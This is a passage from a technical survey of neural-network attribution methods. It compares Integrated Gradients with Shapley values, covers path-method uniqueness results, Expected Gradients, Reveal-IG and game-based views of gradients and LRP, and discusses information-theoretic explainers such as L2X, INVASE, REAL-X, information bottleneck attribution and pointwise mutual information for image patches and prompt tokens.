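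When they applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, they uncovered a defect in the network's design. The method gave several atoms in the same molecule identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. The network never fully combined the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms, so all atoms of the same type with the same numbers of each type of bond contributed identically.

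### Same function, same attribution

Sundararajan and colleagues also require implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions. Gradients satisfy this because they depend only on the function the network computes. Shapley values do too, as long as the payoffs depend only on the network's outputs.

DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) do not. Both methods start with the output and pass credit back through the network one layer at a time. In LRP, each neuron divides its credit among its inputs according to how much each contributed to it. DeepLIFT does something similar with the change in each neuron's value since the baseline. These two networks show the problem:

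f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks output 0, so f and g are the same function. For the input (3, 1) and baseline (0, 0), both outputs rise from 0 to 1, and Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. In f, the inner expression rises from −1 to 1 and only half of that rise gets past the outer ReLU, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1. In g, the inner expression rises from 0 to 1 and all of that rise gets through, so the contributions of 2 and −1 are unchanged. LRP also gives f and g different attributions.

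Derivatives avoid this because, by the chain rule, multiplying them layer by layer always gives the derivative of the whole function. The finite differences that DeepLIFT and LRP use don't generally combine in this way.

This failure is more serious for some purposes than for others. Training can arrive at either version of a function by accident, for example because of the random starting weights, and a loan applicant shouldn't get a different explanation because of that. But an engineer who wants to know which neurons carried a signal is asking about the implementation, so the explanation ought to depend on it.

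### Cost sharing with very small players

Suppose several towns share a water system and f(x) is the cost of meeting their demands x₁, …, x_d. The Aumann–Shapley method charges each town its demand multiplied by the average marginal cost along the line from no demand to full demand. This is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

The Shapley value gives the same formula when the players become very small. If each feature is cut into n equal units and every unit is a player, the Shapley value averages a unit's marginal contribution over all the orders in which the units could join. When n is large, almost every order brings in all the features at nearly the same pace, so about a third of each feature is present a third of the way through. These orders stay close to the straight line, and a unit's marginal contribution is therefore close to the derivative at that point on the line.

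For example, the function f(x) = x₁x₂² rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1).

- The gradient is (x₂², 2x₁x₂) = (1, 2). Multiplying by the input changes nothing, and the scores add up to 3.
- For Integrated Gradients, both features equal t on the line, so the derivatives are t² and 2t². Their averages are 1/3 and 2/3.
- For the Shapley value, either feature alone gives a payoff of 0. Whichever joins last gets the full 1, and each is last in half of the orders, so the scores are 1/2 and 1/2.

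If each feature is cut into n units, the Shapley values of the units of x₁ add up to (2n + 1)/(6n):

| Units per feature | Total for x₁ | Total for x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (ordinary Shapley value) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 0.650 |
| 100 | 0.335 | 0.665 |
| Limit (Integrated Gradients) | 0.333 | 0.667 |

### Shapley values as an average over paths

We can also compare the two methods by drawing the joining orders as paths. In the example, the possible inputs form a square with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite one. If x₁ joins first, the path runs along the bottom edge to (1, 0) and then up to (1, 1). Integrating the gradient along the bottom edge gives x₁ a score of 0, because x₂ is 0 there and the output doesn't change. On the second edge, x₂ gets a score of 1. The other order follows the other two edges and gives x₁ the score of 1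 instead. The Shapley value averages the scores over both paths.

With d features, there are d! such paths, each switching on one feature at a time. The Shapley value averages over all of them, while Integrated Gradients uses a single path through the interior. Integrated Gradients therefore takes far less computation and uses different information. Shapley values depend only on the function's values at the corners. For example, x₁x₂² and x₁x₂ agree at every corner, so they have the same Shapley values at (1, 1), even though x₂ has a stronger effect in the first.

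Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that, for a product of powers with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients divides the output in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally among the features in the product. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at the input (2, 2), x₁ gets 100/101 of the output under Integrated Gradients and half under the Shapley value. They consider the equal split naive because x₁ is multiplied in a hundred times.

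An example from Sundararajan and colleagues is less favorable to Integrated Gradients. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), x₁ is the smaller feature all along the line, so it gets all the credit and x₂ gets none. But the output would also be 0 if x₂ were 0, so the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. They admit that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

The rule for products also implies that the two methods agree when a function is a sum of terms in which no feature is multiplied by itself. Every exponent is then 1, so both methods split each term equally among its features, and because both methods are linear, their scores for the whole sum also match. For example, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the 0.1 and both 10s in the previous section's product x₁x₂x₃ a score of 3.33 each, as the Shapley value does. It is therefore no better for users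 who find that answer uninformative.

### The dispute over uniqueness

A path method integrates gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues stated that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, the null-feature axiom, linearity and completeness. They added that the straight line, which their method uses, is the only path that preserves symmetry, meaning that two interchangeable features with the same value and the same baseline value get the same score. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, could also satisfy all these axioms.

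The claim about path methods rested on a theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004 for cost sharing. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn pointed out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) that his assumptions don't hold for neural networks. In Friedman's setting, higher demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can rise or fall as a feature increases, so attributions have to allow negative scores, which makes possible some methods that Friedman's theorem excludes.

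Paths that double back are an example. Take f(x) = x₁x₂ and a path that goes around the square from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Integrating along it gives x₁ a score of −1 and x₂ a score of 2. The scores add up to 1, and the other three axioms also hold. But f never falls when x₁ rises from 0 to 1, so a negative score for x₁ makes no sense, and no average over paths that only move forward could produce it. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average over paths when paths that double back are allowed.

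The claim about symmetry also has a gap, which Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas found in 2021. The symmetry condition applies only when two features have equal values and equal baseline values. A method can therefore follow the straight line in those cases, take any other path in the rest, and still satisfy the condition.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the first claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline to their actual values. Only averages over paths on which no feature moves backward satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and the null-feature axiom. To prove this, they added a linear function steep enough to make the network's output non-decreasing, applied Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then subtracted the linear part.

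Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both belong to this family, so something else has to separate them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer several ways to single out Integrated Gradients:

- Among methods with a single forward-moving path, it is the only one that preserves symmetry and is unaffected by a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Invariance to units forces the path to keep the same shape for every input, which closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found.
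- Among all methods that use a baseline, it is the only one that satisfies linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, invariance to units and proportionality. Proportionality requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores be proportional to the features' values.
- It is also the only one that satisfies linearity, completeness, the null-feature axiom and symmetric monotonicity, at least for smooth functions. Symmetric monotonicity compares scores per unit of change. If the output responds at least as strongly to one feature as to another at every point between baseline and input, the first feature's score per unit must be at least as high.

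For the function f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)³, the output at the input (1, 3) is 64. Integrated Gradients attributes 16 to x₁ and 48 to x₂, which is 16 per unit for both. The Shapley values are 19 and 45, which is 19 per unit for x₁ but only 15 for x₂, even though the output depends only on their sum. If x₁ and x₂ are dollars that two people invested in the same fund, the Integrated Gradients split is clearly fairer. If they are a patient's age and blood pressure, it is hard to see why credit per unit should be equal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for cost sharing than for machine learning, and they doubt that any single attribution method is best.

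Sarpong and Commey overstate their objection that every such characterization fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, since the results based on proportionality and symmetric monotonicity cover all methods that use a baseline. A fairer objection is that the axioms bring in the straight line indirectly, and that someone with no reason to accept proportionality has no reason to accept the line.

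Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, separate the choice of path from the rule for sharing credit along it. They prove that once the path is fixed, integrating the gradient along it is the only rule that meets their conditions. Their main assumption is that a feature's score depends only on how fast that feature is changing the output at each point of the path. The proof compares the network with a second function in which feature i changes the output at the same rates and the other features have no effect. In that function, the null-feature axiom gives the other features a score of zero, so by completeness feature i gets the whole change in output, which is the integral of its rates along the path. Feature i has the same rates in the original network, so by the main assumption it has the same score there.

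Zhang and colleagues choose the path with a generative model that gradually turns random noise into realistic images, looking for the flow that does this with the least total movement. In the ideal case, each image moves in a straight line, so the method reduces to Integrated Gradients with a different baseline for each input. A trained model only approximates the ideal flow, so its paths can bend.

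### Averaging over baselines

Integrated Gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a feature equal to its baseline value always gets zero. With a black baseline, the black ball is still invisible. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoid choosing one baseline by averaging over the training data. Their method, Expected Gradients, is

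EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))]

where x′ is a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1. A black pixel can now get a score because most training images have a lighter pixel in the same place. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average prediction, as SHAP values do.

Since the formula is an average, a few random draws give a rough estimate of it. Erion and colleagues used this to train networks with a penalty for undesirable attributions, drawing as few as one baseline per example at each step and relying on the errors to average out over many steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they penalized differences between the attributions of neighboring pixels. At high levels of image noise, the resulting network was more than twice as accurate as an ordinary one, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. When they limited this loss to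 one percentage point, the gain in robustness was modest. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a single baseline per step gives lower-quality attributions than a full axiomatic method, which makes the penalties less effective.

### Revealing the input gradually

Expected Gradients still evaluates the network at individual points on straight lines, and the network's behavior far from the input can affect the result. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, demonstrated this with a function of two features whose output has a small bump. They moved the bump around a circle and recorded the attribution at the point (1, 1), which the bump never came near. The Integrated Gradients scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the line from the baseline to (1, 1). Murphy and Shrestha call these effects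 shadows.

Their alternative, Reveal-IG, follows a path through probability distributions. At the start, the distribution is broad and contains little information about the input. It then narrows until it is concentrated around the input. At each stage, the relevant output is the network's average over the current distribution:

G(θ) = E[f(z)], with z drawn from q_θ

For images, q_θ is a normal distribution for each color value of each pixel, with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². The means start at 0 and move to the actual values, while the standard deviations shrink from 1 to a small final value, such as 0.25. A feature's score adds up the changes in G due to its own mean and its own variance:

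aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂G/∂μᵢ · dμᵢ/dt + ∂G/∂ℓᵢ · dℓᵢ/dt] dt, where ℓᵢ = log σᵢ²

The proof of completeness still applies because this is a line integral too, with distribution parameters as coordinates. The early, broad distributions average over a large area, so a distant bump has less influence. In the bump experiment, the shadow was weaker but still present. On 100 photographs, Integrated Gradients accumulated most of its attribution early on the path, when the image was still far from the original, while Reveal-IG accumulated most of it late.

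Reveal-IG can be seen as a gradual version of SHAP. In SHAP, a feature jumps from unknown to fully known. Murphy and Shrestha split each jump into k smaller steps and averaged over the possible orders. As k increased, the scores moved from the SHAP values toward those of Reveal-IG, much as cutting features into units turns Shapley values into Integrated Gradients.

Using a distribution as the reference can matter more than the shape of the path. In the table, "normal" means that an unknown feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of the other feature. For the Reveal-IG row, the means are assumed to rise, and the variances to fall to zero, at a steady rate.

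| Method, for x₁x₂² at (1, 1) | Reference | x₁ | x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 0) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Shapley value | normal | 1 | 0 |
| Expected Gradients | normal | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Reveal-IG | normal | 5/6 | 1/6 |

Each row adds up to 1, but the normal reference makes x₁ the more important feature. Under that reference, x₂² averages 1, so learning that x₂ = 1 doesn't change the expected output. If the schedule reduced the variances faster at the start, Reveal-IG would give more credit to x₂.

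Reveal-IG has drawbacks. It treats pixels as independent, which they aren't. If the final distribution still has some width, the scores add up to the change in the average output, not exactly to f(x). The method also takes about 1.1 seconds per image on the image classifier ResNet-50, compared with 0.17 seconds for Integrated Gradients. For tabular data, it moves weight among the values in the training set, so it works even for models without gradients, such as ensembles of decision trees. But on a bicycle-rental dataset it took about 1.5 seconds per prediction, while Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

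### A game between two opponents

Game theory also has a link to gradients that doesn't involve sharing. In *Relu and softplus neural nets as zero-sum turn-based games*, Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2025) proved that a ReLU network's output equals the value of a game between two opponents, which is the expected payoff if both play as well as possible. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) adapts their game to reproduce attribution methods.

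In the adapted version, called the Stopping Game, play starts at the output neuron and moves back one layer at a time. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is either stops, ending the game, or continues. If they continue, a neuron in the previous layer is picked at random, with probabilities proportional to the absolute values of the connecting weights, and the stakes are multiplied by the sum of those absolute values. If the weight leading to the picked neuron is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. Biases add payoffs along the way, and a player who reaches an input feature on their turn wins its value from the opponent.

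In the game for the network ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) with input (3, 1), the stakes triple if the first player continues. Play then has a 2/3 chance of reaching x₁, where the first player wins 3, and a 1/3 chance of reaching x₂, where the opponent wins 1. The expected payoff is 3 × (2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 1) = 5, which is the network's output. If the input were (0, 1), the first player would lose 1 on average by continuing, so they would stop and get 0, which is again the network's output. In general, the best strategy is to continue exactly when a neuron's weighted sum is positive, which is also when ReLU passes the sum on.

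The gradient for each feature is how often play reaches it, weighted by the stakes. Arrivals on the first player's turn count as positive and arrivals on the opponent's turn as negative. In the example, x₁ gets 3 × 2/3 = 2 and x₂ gets −3 × 1/3 = −1, which are the partial derivatives. The game also reproduces the gradient's weaknesses. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the opponent stops at the inner ReLU, so play never reaches x and x gets a score of 0.

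The Routing Game extends the idea to LRP. If a neuron holds credit R, LRP's αβ rules give αR to the inputs that raised its value and −βR to those that lowered it, divided within each group in proportion to the inputs' contributions. The rules require α − β = 1 so that credit is conserved. In the same example, x₁ contributes 6 and x₂ contributes −1 to an output of 5. With α = 2 and β = 1, x₁ gets 10 and x₂ gets −5. With α = 1 and β = 0, they get 5 and 0.

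In the Routing Game, players choose where to go next and earn a bonus for unpredictable choices. At the bonus's standard strength, the best strategy is to pick each neuron with a probability proportional to its contribution, and counting arrivals then gives the αβ scores exactly. A weaker bonus makes players favor the largest contributions more strongly, which produces sharper maps. Researchers can therefore use the game to find new variants of LRP as well as to reproduce the old ones. They can also compare two networks by the routes players take through them, which can differ even if the final maps look alike.

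This game is noncooperative. Its two players have opposite interests, and the features, which are the players in SHAP, are places where play can end. Nobody forms a coalition or divides a joint gain, so the Shapley axioms don't apply, and the fact that an equilibrium exists doesn't make the resulting scores fair. *Playing the Network Backward* describes SHAP as a separate and complementary game. It also acknowledges that a network's architecture doesn't determine a unique game. Its exact results cover only ReLU networks and, for transformers, attention patterns held fixed at their observed values. The games depend on the network's weights, so two networks that compute the same function correspond to different games, and the αβ rules can still give them different attributions.

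## The case for measuring information

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both divide an amount of output among the features. Other methods identify the features that carry the information the network uses. A radiologist checking a network's diagnosis, for example, may want to know which few patches of an X-ray are enough to support it, rather than how many points each patch added to the score. Information theory suits this task because it can measure the information in a whole group of features together, without assuming that they act separately.

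### Selecting features with L2X

Learning to Explain, or L2X, selects k features for each input, where the user chooses k. The aim is to maximize the mutual information between the selected features X_S and the network's output Y. Here Y is a label drawn from the network's own probabilities, so if the network gives "positive" a probability of 0.8, Y is "positive" 80% of the time. The mutual information has two parts:

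I(X_S; Y) = H(Y) + E[log P(Y | X_S)]

The entropy H(Y) is the same whatever the selection, so the task is to select features from which the output is easy to predict. The difficulty is P(Y | X_S), because the network accepts only complete inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore train a second network, Q, to estimate this probability from an input in which zeros replace the unselected features. The estimate gives a lower bound:

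E[log P(Y | X_S)] ≥ E[log Q(Y | X_S)]

The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence of P from Q, which is never negative. Suppose two labels are equally likely and the selected features indicate the right one nine times in ten, like the witness to the coin toss in the first section. The features then carry 0.53 bits of information about the label. If Q gives the indicated label a probability of only 0.7, the bound is 0.36 bits, and it rises to 0.53 as Q approaches P. Training adjusts the selector and Q together to raise the bound.

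Gradient descent also needs small changes in the selector to cause small changes in the result, but a feature is either in the subset or out of it. L2X gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax trick. The selector gives each feature a probability pᵢ. Adding a random number Gᵢ from the Gumbel distribution to each log pᵢ, and then taking the feature with the largest sum, draws a feature with exactly these probabilities. L2X replaces "take the largest" with a smooth version:

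Cᵢ = exp[(log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ] / Σⱼ exp[(log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ]

If three features have sums of −0.2, −0.5 and −1.5, a temperature τ of 1 gives them weights of about 0.50, 0.37 and 0.14. L2X uses a temperature of 0.1, which gives about 0.95, 0.05 and almost 0, so nearly all the weight goes to one feature. To select k features, L2X repeats the draw k times, keeps each feature's largest weight, and multiplies the input by these weights. Two draws can select the same feature, so a training step sometimes uses fewer than k features.

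After training, the selector ranks the features of a new input in a single forward pass, and the top k features are the explanation. KernelSHAP and LIME need thousands of runs of the original network for each input. For 10,000 inputs, L2X was much faster than both, even counting its training time.

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on four artificial data sets where they knew which features mattered. They trained a network on each set, ranked the features of 10,000 inputs, and recorded the median rank of the ones that mattered. A perfect method would give a median rank of 1.5 with two relevant features, 2.5 with four, and 3 with five.

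| Data set | True features | Most successful methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XOR | x₁ and x₂, through their product | L2X, SHAP and DeepLIFT |
| Orange skin | x₁ to x₄, through the sum of their squares | All near perfect, L2X and LIME the most consistent |
| Nonlinear additive | x₁ to x₄, each through its own curve | L2X |
| Switch | x₁, plus either x₂ to x₅ or x₆ to x₉ depending on x₁ | L2X |

Chen and colleagues gave L2X some advantage by setting k to the true number of features. The switch data also suit L2X because it learns from many inputs which features matter in which cases.

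To explain a network that classifies movie reviews, L2X picked ten words from each review. The reviews average 231 words. With only those ten words as input, the network gave its original answer for over 90% of the reviews. People who saw the ten words agreed with the network on 84.4% of 500 reviews, compared with 83.3% for people reading complete reviews in an earlier study. For a second network, L2X picked a single sentence from each review. With only that sentence, the network kept its answer about 85% of the time, and people agreed with it 77.4% of the time. On images of the digits 3 and 8, four patches out of 49 were enough to reproduce 95.8% of a third network's answers.

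The human results are weaker evidence than they look. People who can tell whether ten words sound positive still can't tell whether the network relied on them. A selector that classified the sentiment of a mixed review and then displayed ten words with the same tone would also do well.

### INVASE and the encoding problem

A fixed k is awkward because some inputs need more features than others. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number vary. Their selector gives each feature its own probability of inclusion, and training maximizes

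E[log Q(Y | X_S) − λ|S|]

where |S| is the number of selected features. A feature is worth including only if it raises the log-probability of the label by more than λ. A third network, which sees every feature, makes the training less noisy but doesn't change the goal. As Covert and colleagues point out, Q learns to predict the true labels rather than another network's output, so they regard Q itself as the model that INVASE explains.

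In both methods the selector and Q learn together, and Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that this allows the selector to pass on the answer through its choice of features. A small example shows how. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the label is "same" if they match and "different" if they don't. Either feature alone carries zero bits about the label. But a selector limited to one feature can use the following code:

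| x₁ | x₂ | Label | Selected feature | Q's answer | Probability of the label from the value alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | same | x₁ = +1 | same | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | same | x₁ = −1 | same | 0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | different | x₂ = −1 | different | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | different | x₂ = +1 | different | 0.5 |

Q is always right because it learns that the selector picks x₁ for "same" and x₂ for "different", so it can ignore the features' values. The selector has done the classifying, and the explanation names only one feature even though the label depends on both.

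The mistake comes from the lower bound. The selector uses the whole input to choose S, so the choice is evidence about the label. Q learns to use both the values and the choice, so the bound applies to their combined information. In this example that is 1 bit, and the values alone contribute none of it.

A penalty on the number of features makes the problem worse. The penalty is 2λ for selecting both features and λ for the code above. Another code, which selects nothing for "same" and x₁ for "different", lowers the average penalty to λ/2. Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under such a penalty never selects more than one feature. If the label is uncertain, the choice of features can encode probabilities in the same way.

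They also proved that the best solution leaves out features whose only role is to decide which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, for instance, a high level of the protein troponin indicates heart injury, so a doctor predicting the risk of death should look at cardiac imaging. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can show Q the imaging result in the first case and the X-ray in the second, and Q can infer the troponin level from which one it receives. Troponin therefore never appears in the explanation, although it affects every prediction.

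### REAL-X and EVAL-X

Jethani and colleagues solve this by training the predictor separately, on random subsets of the features. For each training example, a coin toss decides whether to keep or hide each feature. These choices carry no information about the label, so the predictor can learn only from the values of the features it sees. Their method, REAL-X, trains a selector against this predictor, with the same kind of penalty as INVASE. In the example, the predictor gives the correct label a log-probability of −0.69 (in natural logarithms) when it sees a single feature and 0 when it sees both. REAL-X therefore selects both as long as 2λ is less than 0.69.

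EVAL-X uses a predictor of the same kind to test selections from any method. In the example, it would give each one-feature selection a probability of 0.5 and so expose the code. On handwritten digits, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X was selecting one pixel per image, and 11.4% is about the accuracy of guessing among ten digits. This version of L2X was an extreme case because Jethani and colleagues gave each method the smallest selection that kept its accuracy within five percentage points of a model with all the pixels. This rule favors encoding wherever it is possible. The result still shows that a high score from a jointly trained predictor is no evidence for an explanation. It applies less to the movie reviews, because Chen and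 colleagues checked those selections with the original network, which had not learned a code from the selector.

The chest X-ray results support the same conclusion. On a data set in which about half the patients had an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75% to 54% when measured with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose the condition. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. On three artificial data sets with a feature like troponin, REAL-X always selected that feature, while L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%. However, up to 11% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with at most about 3% for INVASE.

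EVAL-X may also give poor probabilities for small selections of pixels. It is trained on selections made by random coin tosses, which keep about 392 of a digit image's 784 pixels and rarely fewer than 350, so it is trained on almost no selections of 50 pixels or fewer. This hardly matters for the single pixels that L2X selects, since nobody could read a digit from one pixel, but it could matter when comparing two reasonable sparse selections.

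### Adding noise inside the network

Instead of training a separate predictor, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, measured information inside the original network. Their method, information bottleneck attribution (IBA), replaces part of the signal in one layer with noise and finds out how much the network can lose without changing its answer. Each activation R in the layer becomes

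Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε, with ε drawn from N(μ, σ²)

where μ and σ² are the activation's usual mean and variance. At λ = 1 the signal passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise remains. Every activation has its own λ. The method adjusts them all to minimize

L = classification loss + β × information passed

The first term keeps the class score high, and the second removes information not needed to predict the class. A larger β removes more. The network's weights stay fixed. The search starts with λ at 0.993, so almost all the signal passes, and takes ten steps. Each step uses ten noisy copies of the image, for a total of 100 runs of the network.

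The information passed is the mutual information between R and Z. This is the average KL divergence of P(Z | R) from P(Z), but nobody can compute P(Z) because it depends on the activations for all possible images. Schulz and colleagues replace it with a simple distribution Q(Z), in which every activation is normal with its usual mean and variance and independent of the others. The error from doing this has a known direction:

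I(R; Z) = E[D(P(Z | R)‖Q(Z))] − D(P(Z)‖Q(Z))

The last term is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. The first term, the estimate, is therefore an upper bound on the true information.

For a single activation that lies r standard deviations from its mean, the estimate in bits is

[−ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²r²)/2 − 1/2] / ln 2

The estimate is zero when λ = 0. When λ = 0.5, it is 0.46 bits for a typical activation (r = 0) and 1.18 bits for an unusual one (r = 2). If the activation really is normally distributed, the estimate averages 0.64 bits over many images, while the true mutual information is 0.50 bits. The overestimate grows when activations repeat each other. For two activations that always have the same value, the estimates add up to 1.28 bits, but together the activations pass only 0.79 bits.

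IBA draws the map by adding up the bits at each position in the layer and enlarging the result to the size of the image. In one photograph of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received almost none. Since the estimate is an upper bound, a region with zero bits passes no information, and the network can recognize the monkeys without the tree. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients do not offer this guarantee, because positive and negative effects can cancel out to give a score of zero. Schulz and colleagues report that IBA outperformed gradient methods in most of their tests.

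The guarantee is that the network doesn't need a zero-bit region, but Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the network may still use one when no noise is added. In the earlier example of the dog's ears, IBA can let through the information from one ear and erase the other, while occlusion gives both ears zero and the Shapley value splits the credit between them.

Schulz and colleagues also argue that bits provide an absolute scale for comparing images and models. The scale is only partly absolute, because the number of bits depends on the layer and on β. When they reduced β by a factor of ten, the map looked similar but more information passed through. A figure of 3 bits per pixel therefore depends on the method's settings as well as the network.

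### Bottlenecks in other places

IBA requires a layer whose positions correspond to positions in the input. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applied the method to language models, where each token (a word or word fragment) has its own row of numbers in the layer. A token's score is the sum of the information in its row.

For images, choosing a layer involves a trade-off. Deep layers are coarse, so the enlarged map is blurry. In early layers, neighboring activations largely repeat each other, so the estimate of the information is far too high and the penalty removes too much. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) showed that a broom in a photograph gradually disappeared from the map as they moved the bottleneck toward the input.

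Their method, InputIBA, combines the advantages of both ends in three steps:

1. Run IBA on a deep layer, where the estimate is most accurate.
2. Find a mask on the input pixels that produces the same distribution of activations in that layer. A generator proposes masked images, and a second network learns to tell the resulting activations from those in step 1, which pushes the generator to improve.
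3. Run the bottleneck again on the pixels themselves, using the mask from step 2 in place of IBA's simple assumption about P(Z).

In the third step, a pixel that the earlier mask passes in full adds nothing to the penalty, and a pixel that it blocks adds as much as in IBA. The final map has the same resolution as the image. InputIBA also works for recurrent networks, which process text word by word. It picked out relevant words in a movie review that plain IBA had highlighted almost completely. But its map shows the strength of the final mask, from 0 to 1, so it lacks the unit that made IBA attractive. InputIBA takes 24 seconds per image on a fast graphics card, and it still treats the pixels as independent.

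In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the evidence for a class may be spread over many layers. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* that a bottleneck in a single layer misses some of this evidence. Their method, CoIBA, puts bottlenecks in several layers at once, from layer 4 to layer 12 in a standard-sized model, and uses the same λ for a patch in all of them. A patch that would be discarded based on one layer alone can then be kept because it is needed in another. They derive an upper bound for the information in each layer, so the guarantee that discarded information is unnecessary holds for every targeted layer.

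*TIB* (2026) extends the approach to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It places a bottleneck in the ninth layer of both the image and text parts, and adds a small branch that predicts how much noise each example should receive. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) builds the bottlenecks into a vision transformer during training, at the points where attention passes information between patches. This avoids disturbing a finished network with noise, but the method can't explain a network already trained without bottlenecks.

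### Information from one patch

Pointwise mutual information gives a more direct measure. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, compare the network's probabilities with and without one patch xᵢ:

PMI(y; xᵢ) = log₂ [p(y | x) / p(y | x without xᵢ)]

A positive value means the patch supports class y, and a negative value means it counts against that class. To estimate the denominator, the method fills the gap with eight plausible patches and averages the network's probabilities. A separate generative network produces these patches from the surrounding part of the image. A patch therefore gets a large value only if it is relevant to the class and hard to guess from its surroundings.

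The information gain is the average of the PMI over all classes, weighted by the network's probabilities for the full image. It equals the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the patch, so it is never negative. It measures how informative the patch is without reference to any one class.

For example, Yi and colleagues found a photograph of an ox that a network classified as a hartebeest, an African antelope. The ox's face supported "ox" but its horns supported "hartebeest", because all the hartebeests in the training images had horns and many of the oxen didn't. With invented probabilities, the calculation for the horns would look like this:

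| Class | With horns | Without horns | PMI in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hartebeest | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.58 |
| Ox | 0.3 | 0.7 | −1.22 |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The information gain is 0.6 × 1.58 − 0.3 × 1.22 = 0.58 bits.

The information gain is most useful when the network's prediction is uncertain. For one image, the top three classes were bassoon, stethoscope and horn, with probabilities of 0.08, 0.07 and 0.07. A map for any one of these classes would explain little, but the information gain showed that the network was responding mainly to the stethoscope. The PMI maps also revealed unwanted shortcuts, such as the person on a swing supporting the class "swing" more than the swing itself did, because most training images for that class included a rider.

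The main practical drawback is speed, since a pair of maps takes up to half an hour per image. Yi and colleagues say that rougher approximations could reduce this to a couple of minutes. The method also removes only one patch at a time, so, like occlusion, it can miss features that can replace each other, such as the dog's ears.

### Information from one token

A language model can supply its own replacements for a missing feature, because it already assigns a probability to every sequence of tokens. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use this to score each token of a prompt p by how much it raised the probability of the response r:

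A = log [P(r | p) / P(r | p with the token unknown)]

This is the same quantity as the PMI of a patch, with a whole response in place of a class. The denominator is a weighted average of the original response's probability with each token in the vocabulary placed in the open position. Each token's weight is its probability given the rest of the prompt. Language models predict only from left to right, so this weight has to be calculated with Bayes' rule. It is proportional to the probability of the token after the earlier tokens, multiplied by the probability of the later tokens once that token is in place.

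Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the response is "Paris". The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 when the country is "France" and 0.02 when it is any other country, and the rest of the prompt makes "France" 25% likely. The denominator is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.24, and the score of "France" is log₂(0.9/0.24) = 1.9 bits.

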